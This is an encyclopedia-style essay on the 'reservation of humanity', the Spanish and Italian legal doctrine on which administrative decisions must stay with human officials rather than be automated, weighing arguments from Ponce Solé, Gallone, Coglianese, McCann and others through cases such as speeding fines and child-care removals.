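# The reservation of humanity: public decisions kept for human beings when administrations use AI

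## What it means to reserve a decision to a human being

The reservation of humanity is the idea that the law should keep certain public decisions for human beings, no matter how capable machines become. The phrase translates the Spanish *reserva de humanidad* and the Italian *riserva di umanità*, and administrative lawyers in Spain and Italy have written much of the literature on it. They ask which decisions bodies such as the tax office or the social services department may leave to software, and which must stay with an official who answers for the outcome.

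Two cases show how widely public decisions can differ. On Spanish roads, a camera measures the speed of a passing car, and a central office processes the notice automatically. According to the textbook chapter *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* (Cerrillo Martínez, 2026), the office has handled more than twenty million speeding notices this way since the government set it up in 2007. By contrast, when a social services department decides whether to remove a child from its parents and place it in care, officials read reports from the school and the doctor, talk to the family, and judge how serious the danger at home is and whether support for the parents would end it.

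Many lawyers would let a machine decide the fine but keep the child's case for a person. To explain why, they need to distinguish the two cases by how much room the law leaves the authority and by the kind of software that could do the work.

### The definition and the history of the phrase

The best-known definition of a reservation of humanity comes from Juli Ponce Solé, professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona. *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (Ponce Solé, 2024) describes it as a human decision to exclude AI from certain fields because its use there is unsuitable under the rule of law. On this account, people make this choice through the ordinary means of a democratic state. The choice is also a legal judgement, so a system could be fast, cheap and usually right and still be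 unsuitable.

Ponce Solé proposes a narrower rule than the definition, which, read literally, would keep AI out of a field altogether. He would bar the full automation of discretionary decisions, unless a statute expressly allows it and justifies the exception, and he accepts AI as an aid to the official in every kind of case. In *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (2025), he describes the permitted use as one in which the system supplies a guide and a human decision-maker adapts it to the case. Pedraza Córdoba's lecture slides, *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, give a stricter reading, equating the reservation with doing without such systems in the decision process. Under her reading, the social services department would not run a risk score on the child at all, whereas Ponce Solé's rule would let it look at the score, provided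 that an official then decided.

He also ties his reservation to the present state of the technology and to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when risks are uncertain. His reservation is therefore provisional, at least in theory, and weaker than the general idea, which keeps a decision for human beings however capable the AI is.

Ponce Solé recounts that he first heard the phrase "reservation of humanity" from a colleague, Professor Silvia Díez, at one of the seminars on legal theory and method that Spanish public lawyers hold every six months. He brought it into the Spanish debate on AI in 2019, in a text that recommended banning AI in the exercise of discretionary powers. The underlying idea was older. Cerrillo Martínez notes that the Spanish scholar Valero had argued in 2007 that authorities should not exercise discretionary powers automatically.

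In Italy the phrase came into general use through Giovanni Gallone, a member of the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, who put it in the title of his 2023 book *Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative*. In reviews of the book, Menéndez Sebastián (2023), in *Giovanni Gallone*, credited Ponce Solé with coining the phrase, while De Luca (2023), in *G. Gallone, Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative*, traced it more loosely to Iberian scholarship. English usage has not settled. Ponce Solé's slides, *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), use both "human reserve" and "humanity reserve", and the abstract of his 2024 article uses "reservation of humanity".

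Ponce Solé draws on a sense of "reservation" that is familiar to Spanish lawyers. Spain's basic statute on public employment reserves the exercise of certain public powers for career civil servants, although public bodies also employ staff on other terms. It does so because career officials have a special status that protects their impartiality and helps them resist pressure from politicians or private lobbies. The rule excludes anyone without that status, even someone who would reach the same decision. Ponce Solé thinks similar reasoning lies behind laws that already require a human decision-maker, which settle who is fit to hold the power before anyone asks how good a particular decision is.

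The comparison with work reserved for career civil servants explains the form of the rule better than its content. Software could not become a person in the way that an employee on another kind of contract could become a career civil servant, and someone still has to show what a person brings to the decision that software lacks. Ponce Solé's answer is mainly empathy and common-sense reasoning.

### Bound powers, discretionary powers and the margin of appreciation

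A power is bound when the law fixes its outcome once the facts are established. Suppose a statute gives a free bus pass to every resident over sixty-five. Once the office has confirmed the applicant's age and address, it must issue the pass. The power to impose the speeding fine is also bound, as long as the law sets the amount for each band of excess speed.

A discretionary power leaves the authority a choice between several lawful outcomes. A council with money for one playground may lawfully build it in either of two neighbourhoods. The care case often involves such a choice too, since the department may be able to leave the child at home with support, place it with relatives or find a foster family.

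Ponce Solé argues that an authority with discretion must gather the necessary information, weigh the relevant factors, leave out the irrelevant ones and give reasons, to reach the best decision it can for the general interest. He rejects the traditional view in Spanish doctrine that discretion is a freedom to choose between options to which the law is indifferent. If the law were indifferent between two playgrounds, a machine's pick or a coin toss would do as well as the council's choice. The case for reserving discretion to human beings therefore depends on a demanding account of what discretion involves.

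The margin of appreciation, the room to judge whether an open legal term fits the case, lies between the two kinds of power. Suppose that a tax office must cancel a debt where payment would cause "hardship". The office has no choice once it finds hardship, but somebody has to judge whether the term fits a plumber who lost three months' work to illness and owns his flat. Two careful officials could differ. German law names discretion and the margin of appreciation separately in its provision on automated decisions. Ponce Solé treats the margin as part of discretion wherever the open term calls for a value judgement, including judgements on political, economic, aesthetic or technical grounds. His reservation therefore covers the plumber's case as well as the playground.

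Statute determines whether a power is bound or discretionary, and an administration cannot change this for its own convenience. Ponce Solé cites a Spanish Supreme Court judgment of 28 October 2015 on the prices of certain medicines. The legislature had given the administration discretion in reviewing those prices, but a government decree replaced the review with a calculation whose result followed automatically from a single parameter. The court annulled that part of the decree, which was defective regardless of what software might have carried it out.

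Ponce Solé would allow full automation only for bound powers, and not even there if the procedure obliges the authority to hear the person affected, because a human being has to consider the reply. A driver caught by a traffic camera, for example, might reply that they were rushing an injured passenger to hospital, which the camera did not record and the authority would have to consider.

### Rule-based and machine-learning systems

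The software that could take these decisions also comes in two broad kinds. A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written in advance. For the bus pass, the program needs little more than one line, which issues the pass if the applicant is over sixty-five and lives in the town. This is deduction, and anyone who can read the conditions can check the result against the statute. Stefano Rossa, an Italian legal scholar, links these systems to bound powers in a chapter of de Belvis's *Architetture giuridiche per la transizione digitale*, a collection of conference papers from 2026. He explains that a programmer can make the computer rule match the legal rule, above all where the law leaves the administration no choice.

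A machine-learning system derives its behaviour statistically from data. To build one for the care case, developers might take ten thousand old files, with a record of which children later came to harm, and fit a model that estimates the probability of harm for each new file. The model would take the weight of a missed school week from the old files, along with whatever was wrong or one-sided in them, rather than from a rule someone wrote. Rossa points out that it is hard for an official to verify the output of some of these systems, because not even the programmer knows exactly how the result came about.

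The Italian Council of State drew the same distinction in a 2021 judgment quoted by Rossa. The judges reasoned that a traditional algorithm applies preset rules and parameters, while a machine-learning system constantly works out new criteria for drawing inferences from data. "Constantly" is too strong as a general description, because many developers fix a model before an office starts to use it. Even a fixed model, though, applies criteria that the system worked out during training rather than preset rules.

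Machine learning can be used in exercising bound powers, and rule-based systems in exercising discretionary ones. A speed camera may use a learned model to read the number plate and fixed rules to work out the fine. An authority could also write rules for a discretionary power, for instance by scoring the two neighbourhoods on population and distance to the nearest park and choosing between them by total score. Ponce Solé objects to fully automating discretion with either kind of system, arguing that rules settle in advance a choice that ought to fit the case, and that statistical systems lack the human faculties that the choice requires.

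### Fully automated and assisted decisions

Whatever the software, a decision can be fully automated or assisted. In a fully automated decision, the system issues the outcome with no official directly involved in the individual case. Spain has had a similar statutory definition since 2015, covering any act that a public administration carries out entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without the direct intervention of a public employee. In an assisted decision, which some laws and writers call "semi-automated", an official decides with a forecast, a recommendation or a draft from the machine. Cerrillo Martínez reports that Spanish authorities more often use AI to assist officials than to automate decisions fully.

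The definition of an automated administrative act covers only acts that form part of an administrative procedure. The journeys of a driverless city bus are therefore not automated administrative acts in the strict sense, even though no public employee is driving. Ponce Solé similarly limits his reservation to formal decisions such as individual rulings, contracts, regulations and plans. It leaves out the many services that machines may deliver without deciding anything about a person's rights.

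Lawyers have not always accepted that an act without a human author could be valid. In classical doctrine, an authority acts through the people who hold its offices, and the law attributes their decisions to it. Cerrillo Martínez quotes a Spanish scholar, Martín, who observed in 2009 that a ruling not made by a natural person did not seem to fit that doctrine. Spanish lawyers now widely accept automated acts because statute defines them, and the dispute has moved to discretionary ones.

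### Exclusion, oversight and later review

People who call for "a human in the process" may mean different arrangements. A legislature can exclude AI from the decision, require people to supervise it while it works, or let it decide and offer the person affected a human review afterwards. Ponce Solé's term "reservation of humanity" covers only the first arrangement.

Ponce Solé distinguishes exclusion from oversight. Exclusion means people have decided in advance that a machine will not take the decision in a whole class of cases. Under oversight, which he calls the less drastic technique, they have accepted the machine's use, but supervisors must see that it works correctly and does not violate anyone's rights. Those supervisors must understand the system and be able to override or stop it, as the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

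He mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when computers wrongly indicated that American nuclear missiles had been launched, in both his article and his slides. Petrov judged the report a false alarm and did not act on it. This was oversight at its best, because the person on duty had the knowledge and nerve to disregard the computers. A reservation would have prevented the computers from making the decision to retaliate, whoever was on duty.

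Later review takes place after the machine has made its decision. For a speeding fine this may be enough, since the authority can cancel the fine or return the money. For the child it would be a poor safeguard, because the removal might take place before anyone looked at the file. Review on request also puts the burden on the person affected, who has to learn of the decision, suspect a mistake and find the time to contest it. If that person does not ask for a review, no human being considers the case.

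A law can combine these arrangements. Ponce Solé reads the EU's data protection regulation as reserving decisions to humans in principle, with exceptions. Under some of those exceptions, the person affected has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

The "loop" terms do not help much here, because writers use them differently, and a promise to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean a lot of human involvement or only a little. Ponce Solé uses "human in the loop" for supervision in general. Pedraza Córdoba places a person "in the loop" when the machine's output is one factor among others in the person's judgement, "on the loop" when the machine recommends an outcome, and "out of the loop" when a human is involved only on appeal.

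Several Italian writers use "reservation of humanity" more broadly than Ponce Solé does, to include oversight. Rossa treats it as another name for non-exclusivity, the Italian principle that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject an automated decision. In Gallone's book, as De Luca summarises it, the official makes the final choice to adopt or refuse the machine's result, and learns something even from a result they refuse. In Menéndez Sebastián's reading, Gallone's reservation applies when the administration chooses to automate and has the software built, when it adopts the final decision, and when it reviews that decision.

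Scarselli (2023), in *Note in tema di intelligenza artificiale e di digitalizzazione delle attività umane*, extends the reservation of humanity even further, to digitalisation as such, arguing that remote services in schools, health care and the courts also remove human contact. Used this broadly, the phrase covers a general preference for dealing with people, and it becomes hard to say which decisions are reserved.

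The Spanish and Italian senses lead to the same result in the case of the child but differ on the speeding fine. Ponce Solé and Gallone would both have an official decide about the child, and both would let that official consult a machine. Ponce Solé also accepts a machine that issues the fine, provided that the power is bound and the procedure requires no hearing. Gallone, on De Luca's account, holds that any fully automated administrative decision offends human dignity, so a court could annul it. This would seem to include the fine, though Menéndez Sebastián adds that the principle needs to be applied by degrees in practice.

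Ponce Solé and Gallone also give the legislature different powers. Ponce Solé would let parliament pass an express statute that permits a discretionary decision to be automated and justifies the exception. Gallone ranks the reservation above ordinary statutes, which leaves parliament far less room to lift it.

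## The case for reserving discretionary decisions to people

Ponce Solé and Gallone leave parliament different amounts of room because they argue from different premises. Ponce Solé argues mostly from things that machines cannot do, so a legislature could reconsider his rule if machines improved. Gallone argues from the dignity of the person who receives the decision, which better software would not change. This difference matters in practice now because AI has changed a great deal since Ponce Solé finished his main article in December 2023.

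He bases his demanding account of discretion on the right to good administration, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out and the Spanish Supreme Court finds implicit in the Spanish constitution. He takes the core of this right to be a duty of care, and he asks separately whether rule-based software and machine-learning software could carry out that duty.

### Preset rules and the individual case

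To automate the tax office's decision about hardship with a rule-based system, somebody has to define hardship by conditions, for example that the applicant's income has halved and that they own no property. The plumber who lost three months' work to illness and owns his flat fails both conditions, so the program refuses him without anyone asking whether he can pay. The law left it to the office to judge his case. On Ponce Solé's argument, the office used up its discretion when it wrote the conditions, before it had heard of him.

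English lawyers call this fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, the court held that anyone with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application. Ponce Solé relies on the English scholar Paul Craig, who explains that an authority may adopt a policy, and will normally have to follow it, but must let each individual argue that it should not apply to them. Ponce Solé derives the same prohibition in Spanish law from the duty of care, though he admits that Spanish lawyers have hardly discussed it. In countries with an authoritarian past, lawyers have tended to distrust discretion and to replace it with instructions and guidelines. Such a lawyer might welcome the tax office's two conditions, because they treat all applicants alike.

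The English doctrine also prohibits less than Ponce Solé would. On Craig's account an authority may decide by rule if it remains open to exceptions, so the tax office could let the program decide and have an official handle any objections. Ponce Solé also cites Pilving's comments on a 2022 Estonian bill that would have let authorities automate a discretionary decision where an internal guideline spelled out how to exercise the discretion. Pilving would accept the program's answer only as provisional, and the authority must be able, and obliged, to depart from it when fairness requires. That calls for an official who can take over unusual cases, but not for an official in every case. Somebody still has to notice that a case is unusual, and a plumber who does not know that his illness could matter will not object.

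Language models, the machine-learning systems that read and write ordinary text, can learn of the plumber's illness from his letter and take it into account even though nobody wrote a condition about illness. The objection that the decision is frozen in advance therefore applies much less to them than to the program with two conditions.

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, an article on Canadian public law, argues that no algorithm exercises discretion, because its outputs, however varied, stay within boundaries its makers set beforehand. McCann follows the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who wants front-line officials, as a group, to keep a wide range of moral dispositions. The meaning of a term like "hardship" can then develop through their different answers and the disputes that follow. If a single model makes every hardship decision in the country,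 one disposition replaces several hundred, even if the model is as good as the average official. Whether this is a loss depends on how one regards the variety. Two plumbers with identical debts may get different answers from two offices, which critics of human discretion regard as one of its main faults.

### Empathy and the duty to weigh every factor

Ponce Solé's main objection to machine-learning systems is that machines have no empathy. He starts from the duty to weigh every relevant factor. These factors include the situation of the person concerned, such as their poverty, their disability or an honest mistake. An official has to understand that situation to weigh it, and this takes empathy, which Ponce Solé describes as the capacity to grasp other people's difficulties and adapt one's behaviour to them. Machines do not fall ill, grow old or die, so they cannot put themselves in the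 applicant's place, although they can imitate someone who does. He concludes that a machine cannot meet the duty of care wherever the law leaves room for evaluation.

He anticipates the worry that empathy makes officials partial. He distinguishes empathy from sympathy and compassion, and says an official who can take up several points of view is better placed to be impartial. He also draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people need emotion to decide rationally.

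Ponce Solé also draws on a warning from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that played a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' sentences back into questions. He found that people, including his own secretary, trusted it and treated it as human. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he warned against giving computers tasks that call for real empathy. According to Ponce Solé, the work of a judge or a police officer was among his examples. Software is now far more advanced, but the episode still shows that feeling understood is poor evidence of having been understood. An office that replaced its staff with a chatbot and then pointed to satisfied users would be relying on this evidence.

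Ponce Solé's argument is weakest where it moves from understanding to feeling. The duty of care requires the tax office to give the plumber's illness proper weight. Suppose a system identifies the illness in his letter, works out that it explains the arrears and cancels the debt. A court reviewing the decision would find everything it normally looks for, since it would not ask whether an official had felt anything. Ponce Solé remarks that about one person in a hundred is a psychopath, who lacks empathy and may imitate it, and he describes all AI systems as psychopaths in this sense. But a psychopath can pass a civil service examination, and nobody would annul their decisions for lack of empathy. If it matters that an official can feel, the reason must be something other than the duty of care.

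Ponce Solé does not rule out that machines might one day have empathy. In a footnote, he discusses a 2019 proposal by Kingson Man and Damasio to build machines with something like the body's need to keep itself in a livable state. Such machines might develop feelings and then, perhaps, empathy. He treats this as a hypothesis and expects no change in the short or medium term.

Another reply accepts that people need empathy from the state but denies that the decision-maker has to supply it. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, the American administrative law scholar Coglianese proposes a right to human empathy in place of a right to a human decision. He argues that human decisions are not always empathic, and that a right to them would make the public accept all the flaws of human judgement for the sake of one of its virtues. He would let the system decide and use the staff time it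 frees for people who listen, explain and help. American courts would have to extend the law to require this. The Supreme Court's test for a fair procedure, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Coglianese thinks automation would pass easily because the test does not consider listening. He would have courts ask which interests are important enough that an agency must offer human contact alongside an automated process. His model is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required the state to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits.

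For the plumber this might work well. Someone at the tax office could help him describe his circumstances, and the system would then decide on a fuller account. It seems much less adequate when social services considers taking a child into care. The parents would talk to a social worker who understood them but could change nothing, and they might reasonably feel that this was worse than no conversation. Coglianese partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he allows that compassion may sometimes require an official to override the system. To keep such exceptions from becoming the norm, he suggests limiting them to cases where the system has low confidence in its answer. That would miss some of the people who most need an exception, because a system may be confident about a family precisely when nothing in its data marks their unusual circumstance as important. When officials do override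 the system, a person makes the decision, so in those cases his proposal comes close to Ponce Solé's rule.

### Guessing at the best explanation

Ponce Solé's other objection to machine learning concerns how people reason, and he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a fact, as the bus-pass program does. Induction generalises from past cases, as a risk score fitted to old care files does. Abduction, as the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called it, is guessing what would best explain the facts. A social worker notices that a girl's absences fall on alternate Mondays and wonders whether she is interpreting for her mother at a clinic. If the clinic confirms this, the family needs an interpreter, and there is little reason to consider removing the girl.

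Ponce Solé argues that software can deduce and induce but cannot make the social worker's guess, which draws on common sense and life experience. He quotes the computer scientist Erik Larson, who wrote that we do not know how to mechanise our experience. Ponce Solé repeated the claim unchanged in 2025.

This argument does not hold for the AI of late 2026. Language models routinely propose a diagnosis from a description of symptoms, or work out from an error message why a program failed, and both are guesses at the best explanation of some facts. Given the girl's attendance record and a note that her mother speaks no Spanish, a current model could well suggest the clinic. Decades before Ponce Solé's article, computer scientists were writing diagnostic programs that looked for the disease that best explained the symptoms. His mistake was to infer what a system can do from how it learns. A model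 may acquire its abilities by statistical training on text and still use them to form hypotheses, much as a person who learned chess by memorising games can find a new move. Larson was more careful, and in the passage Ponce Solé quotes he allows that AI might one day capture these leaps automatically.

Ponce Solé also links abduction to empathy, quoting Huys, who holds that abductive reasoning is impossible without it. If so, the diagnoses that models now produce would show that the models have empathy, a conclusion neither writer would want. It is more plausible that abduction does not require empathy, and that a system can guess why a girl misses school without sharing anyone's feelings about it.

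A narrower concern is that a system limited to the file lacks the facts it needs to guess well, however good its reasoning. The social worker can visit the home, notice a packed suitcase in the hall and ask about it. But the system could ask for such information, or an official could collect it. The remaining question is how often machines and officials guess right, and in which kinds of case, which only a comparison of their results can answer.

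### The hearing and the statement of reasons

Spanish law, like the EU Charter, gives a person the right to be heard before an authority takes a decision against them. Ponce Solé thinks only a person can hear someone, so he excludes such decisions from full automation. In the 2025 paper he connects this right to the human intervention that the EU's data protection regulation guarantees in some cases. He also quotes the European Ombudsman, who says good administration includes "being humane and human".

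When Spain adopted its current procedure law in 2015, no available software could follow a letter from the driver with the injured passenger. A language model can follow it, ask for the hospital's certificate and cancel the fine. Ponce Solé's inference has therefore lost most of its force as a claim about ability, but it could still hold as a claim about what a hearing is. Perhaps the driver has not been heard unless a person has taken in what he said, just as an email has not reached a friend if only her spam filter has processed it. Experiments on whether people feel heard by a machine bear on this only in part, because some users of ELIZA felt understood by a program that could not understand them. The data protection regulation does not settle the question either, since it shows only that European legislators wanted a human being in some procedures, not that they were right to.

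Ponce Solé argues that discretionary decisions made by machine-learning systems would be arbitrary, and therefore unlawful, because the authority could not give reasons for them. An authority that exercises discretion has to state the facts, the legal basis and the considerations that led it to choose one lawful option over another. It could not do this with a machine-learning system, because the system is a black box and even its programmers may be unable to trace how it reached a result. A general explanation of how the system works would not be enough, because it is not a legal reason for the particular decision. Gallone makes the same complaint in a passage that Scarselli quotes, and adds that the person affected by the decision cannot grasp part of the reasoning.

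Coglianese disputes this on the basis of American law, which has never required agencies to give exhaustive reasons. An inspector who fines a food business for storing its products too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate but need not explain how it works. By analogy, an agency could describe the type of algorithm and its objective, then show that the algorithm meets that objective at least as well as the officials it replaces. The comparison suits systems that establish facts, such as one that estimates the temperature of a warehouse from sensor data, but it suits discretionary decisions poorly. The parents in the care case want to know why the department chose a foster family over support at home, and a validated success rate does not explain that choice.

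A current language model can write a statement of reasons that cites the school's report and the relevant article, and says why support at home would not have been enough. This answers the objection that such systems can give no reasons at all. But the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced the outcome, and researchers still cannot give a complete account of how a large model arrives at a particular answer. Officials are not transparent either, and some of them surely decide first and find the reasons afterwards. Courts have dealt with this by checking the stated reasons against the file, and they could check a machine's reasons in the same way. But an official who knowingly signs false reasons breaks a duty and can lose her post, whereas a model faces no comparable consequence.

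### Precaution and the burden of proof

Because Ponce Solé relies on the precautionary principle, he wants the legislature to write his ban into law for now and to allow exceptions only by statute. The statute would have to explain why it does not breach the right to good administration. He sums up the demand for a statute as "No Automation Without Representation". A framework law would be enough, without a separate act for each system, provided it was detailed enough to set the limits and the procedure. His approach places the burden of proof on those who want to automate. Several Spanish colleagues, whom he names, see no objection in principle to automating discretion and would presumably place the burden on its opponents.

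One reason for caution applies even if machines are no worse than people. A careless official harms the people whose cases she handles, but an error in a program affects every case the program handles. A system that made as many mistakes as the officials it replaced could still be worse if those mistakes all fell on the same kind of family. However, an engineer can correct a program everywhere at once, and nobody has found a way to correct several hundred officials that quickly.

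Precaution is a reason to reserve decisions to people only until there is enough evidence that AI can make them well. Coglianese describes one possible test. An agency would run the system on a random sample of cases that its officials were deciding in the normal way, and a panel of experts would examine the cases in which the system and the officials disagreed. This would not break Ponce Solé's rule, since the officials would still make every real decision. If the system did well for several years across the range of cases, precaution would no longer support the reservation, and neither would most of the arguments Ponce Solé bases on it.

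### Dignity and moral judgement

The other arguments would survive such a test, because they concern what a decision means when no person takes it. Gallone bases his on the Italian constitution, and Scarselli's long review of his book gives the main steps of the argument with quotations. The framers of 1946 and 1947 had just seen the end of fascism and put the human person at the centre of the new order, with the agreement of Christian Democrats, Communists and liberals. Gallone grants that they had no thought of automated offices, but he thinks the constitution can answer questions they did not foresee. He argues that if the person is the measure and purpose of technical development, a machine can only be an instrument that supports people and does not replace them. He finds the same principle in the EU Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He also reads the right to a fair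 trial in the European Convention on Human Rights as indirectly requiring the administration to keep a human face.

Gallone then bases his argument on conscience, which he understands as awareness of oneself, of others and of the consequences of one's actions. He calls it the last trait that truly sets human beings apart and the precondition of any moral decision. He argues that machines have no conscience, and that a moral being should not have to submit to the judgement of something that cannot make moral judgements. This objection applies however accurate the machine is, so even a system that made better care decisions than any social worker should not judge the parents.

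Scarselli finds this entirely convincing, but the constitutional part leaves a lot open. People who disagree about automation agree that the person stands at the centre of the Italian order. Someone who waits eight months for a disability benefit because the office is short of staff might say that a machine that granted it in a day would better respect her dignity. If, as De Luca reports, Gallone holds that every fully automated administrative decision offends human dignity, his principle also covers more than its rationale supports. Nobody makes a moral judgement about a resident who automatically receives a bus pass on turning sixty-five, and the same is true of many bound decisions. The rationale fits best where an authority assesses how someone has behaved or what they deserve. The idea that someone capable of moral judgement ought to make the assessment has real force when the department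 decides whether two people are fit to raise their daughter. It is a good argument for reserving some discretionary decisions to people, though perhaps not decisions such as the choice between two sites for a playground.

A defender of automation could reply that the department, not the machine, would be judging the parents. Lawyers attribute an official's decision to the authority, and they could attribute a system's output to it in the same way. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone in the department has made the judgement that the law attributes to it.

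### Responsibility for the outcome

McCann argues that officials who exercise discretion commit themselves to a view of what the law means for the person in front of them, knowing what that person stands to lose. An algorithm disperses this commitment. The people who design and buy the system settle most of the policy but never see the families it affects. Front-line staff do see them but may leave responsibility to the system, especially in an office that does not encourage them to think of themselves as moral agents, and then nobody takes responsibility for the decisions. McCann holds that the absence of discretion would be open to criticism even if the algorithm made no more errors for one group than for another, and even if nobody could tell its decisions from those of people.

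Ponce Solé adopts McCann's argument in stronger terms. In his paraphrase, officials would feel the very human temptation to hide behind the machine's decision and avoid answering for it. McCann himself presents this as a danger that good organisation can reduce.

The temptation for officials to hide behind a machine is plausible, but it does not clearly support Ponce Solé's rule, which bans full automation and permits assistance. Under full automation, no official handles the case, so none can hide behind the machine, and a minister who has put a system in charge of hardship decisions will find it hard to blame a clerk. An official can hide behind the machine when she signs a decision it recommended, which Ponce Solé would allow for every kind of power. If officials tend to accept what the screen proposes, as research on automation bias suggests, a reservation could leave them formally responsible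 for choices the machine actually makes.

McCann recognises this and concentrates on how the office around the tool is designed. One of his examples is an animal charity in British Columbia that has the legal power to rehome abandoned dogs. An algorithm reads each adoption form and recommends approval, rejection or a closer look. The employee sees the recommendation, checks whatever the algorithm has highlighted and reads the rest of the form for anything that counts against the recommendation. McCann thinks she has exercised discretion even if she then follows the recommendation, but not if her employer made the tool compulsory without the legislature's direction or set a quota that she could meet only by relying on it. He reasons from Canadian cases on tribunals whose members discuss pending decisions together to keep them consistent. The courts have allowed these meetings as long as attendance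 is voluntary and those who heard the dispute remain free to decide it.

So a statute that only kept the final signature for an official would not meet his requirement. Under his requirement, the law could also require authorities to ensure that officials have the time and standing to disagree, which the ban on full automation does not do.

### Judges who could be judged

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) accepts that machines could be excellent judges, but argues that in a democracy the people who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour of dangerous driving knows that she drives too, and that other jurors might one day apply the same standard to her. This awareness makes judgement a form of self-government, in which equals hold one another to common rules. However accurate a machine's verdicts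 are, it cannot be tried under the same rules, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it has robot defendants.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, connect the idea with mercy, drawing on Aristotle and Seneca. They argue that a judge who could be in the defendant's place is more open to mercy, that no humane legal system can do without mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. They base their argument for keeping some judgements human on duty, so it would hold even if machines produced better results in every measurable way.

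Brennan-Marquez and Henderson had criminal juries in mind, and their argument that those who judge should be liable to the same judgement applies only partly to administration. A tax official pays taxes and may fall ill like any taxpayer, and many social workers are parents. But an immigration officer who refuses a foreigner a residence permit will never need one from her own country. If liability to the same judgement were a condition of legitimate power, much of immigration law would fail it even without AI. The condition also does not separate discretionary from bound powers, since a clerk who processes speeding fines can get one himself. Mercy distinguishes them better, because an authority can be merciful only where the law leaves it a choice.

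Whether mercy can be automated depends on what one means by it. A program can cancel a debt that the office was entitled to collect. If mercy means leniency from someone who might have been in the same position, then no program can show it, but this follows from the definition. The plumber may not care about the difference as long as his debt is gone, but a man on trial for his liberty may, since leniency from another citizen also shows him that he still belongs among his fellow citizens.

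Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. Restraint could be one of these ends. A human judge needs a reason not to be harsh with strangers, and the thought that she might be in their place gives her one. A machine has no anger or ambition to restrain, and its makers could set its severity directly. Reversibility would then be necessary for human judges but might not be for machines.

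Henderson and Brennan-Marquez cannot accept this, because they think it matters that equals judge one another, whatever the results. The disagreement is easiest to see in the care case if a machine reaches the right decision about the child, for good reasons, and no official looks at the file. Anyone who thinks the parents have still been wronged has a reason for the reservation that no improvement in AI will remove, while anyone who disagrees will want to know how often the machine is right compared with the officials.

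## The case against a general reservation

Opponents of a general reservation usually argue first that its defenders compare the machine with an ideal official, who hears everybody and weighs every factor. In their view, the plumber's letter is more likely to reach a tired clerk with several hundred other files. Some also argue that the reservation should not depend on whether a decision involves discretion, or that an authority can exercise its discretion when it designs the system.

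### Real officials as the standard of comparison

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, advise an agency to ask whether a particular tool would do a particular task better than the people who do it now. They note that tired officials miss things and that most people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Groups can make this worse, since members may suppress their doubts to preserve agreement or leave the work to one another. In the American disability benefits system, results differ markedly from one official to the next.

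Coglianese and Lai overreach when they write that these human limits almost single-handedly make the case for using AI in government. Their main examples are the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and the first American response to Covid-19, and they do not claim that AI would have prevented any of them. These cases show that officials fail, but not that a machine would handle the plumber's request better. Their practical advice is more careful. They say an agency should check that the conditions for using AI are in place and that the tool is likely to beat the existing process, which conflicts with any rule that excludes AI before anyone has made the comparison.

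Citing Coglianese and Lai, Ponce Solé accepts that machines process far more information than people and could end "noise", the unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. But he replies that a system predicting from past cases tends to favour the status quo, although people change. Suppose a mother lost custody of one child when she was nineteen and is raising another at thirty-two. A model fitted to old files may count the first removal heavily against her. An official may do the same. Developers could also give older events less weight, so the objection applies more to some systems than to others.

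Alejandro Huergo Lora, professor of administrative law at the University of Oviedo, argues that the complaint about black boxes also applies to officials, because the human mind is much harder to decipher than any AI system. He makes the argument in a paper for a 2024 congress, which Valcárcel Fernández and Hernández González published in *El Derecho Administrativo en la era de la inteligencia artificial*. An official with discretion can usually write valid reasons for more than one outcome. She may choose for the reasons she later writes down, or because of her politics, her career or a dislike of the applicant's lawyer. He gives the example of a court with two templates for requests to suspend an administrative decision, one to grant them and one to refuse them. The wording is entirely predictable, and only the choice of template matters. Spanish courts can annul a decision taken for an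 improper purpose, but he thinks such a purpose is almost impossible to prove.

He argues that judicial review also misses inconsistency. If two panels award research grants on the same points scale, one generously and one strictly, each decision may apply the scale acceptably and would then survive a challenge, because the court compares it with the law and rarely with the other panel's decisions. The same happens with fines, where the legal maximum is often ten times the minimum and regional offices may settle at different points within that range.

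This is a serious criticism of how courts control discretion. Huergo Lora wants authorities to publish their decisions in anonymised form so that AI can find patterns and biases in them, but he does not conclude that a machine should award the grants. Inconsistency is therefore as good a reason to check officials' decisions with AI as to replace the officials, and even a strict reservation could allow such checks.

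Delay is another drawback of human decision-making. Huergo Lora (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones públicas*, writes that Spanish administrations are chronically late and short of staff, that this seriously harms citizens, and that much of the existing staff is busy with routine work. A debate about the quality of decisions can easily overlook people who are still waiting for one. Huergo Lora considers it almost obligatory to use software for simple bound decisions, so that officials can supervise it and help the public to use and understand it.

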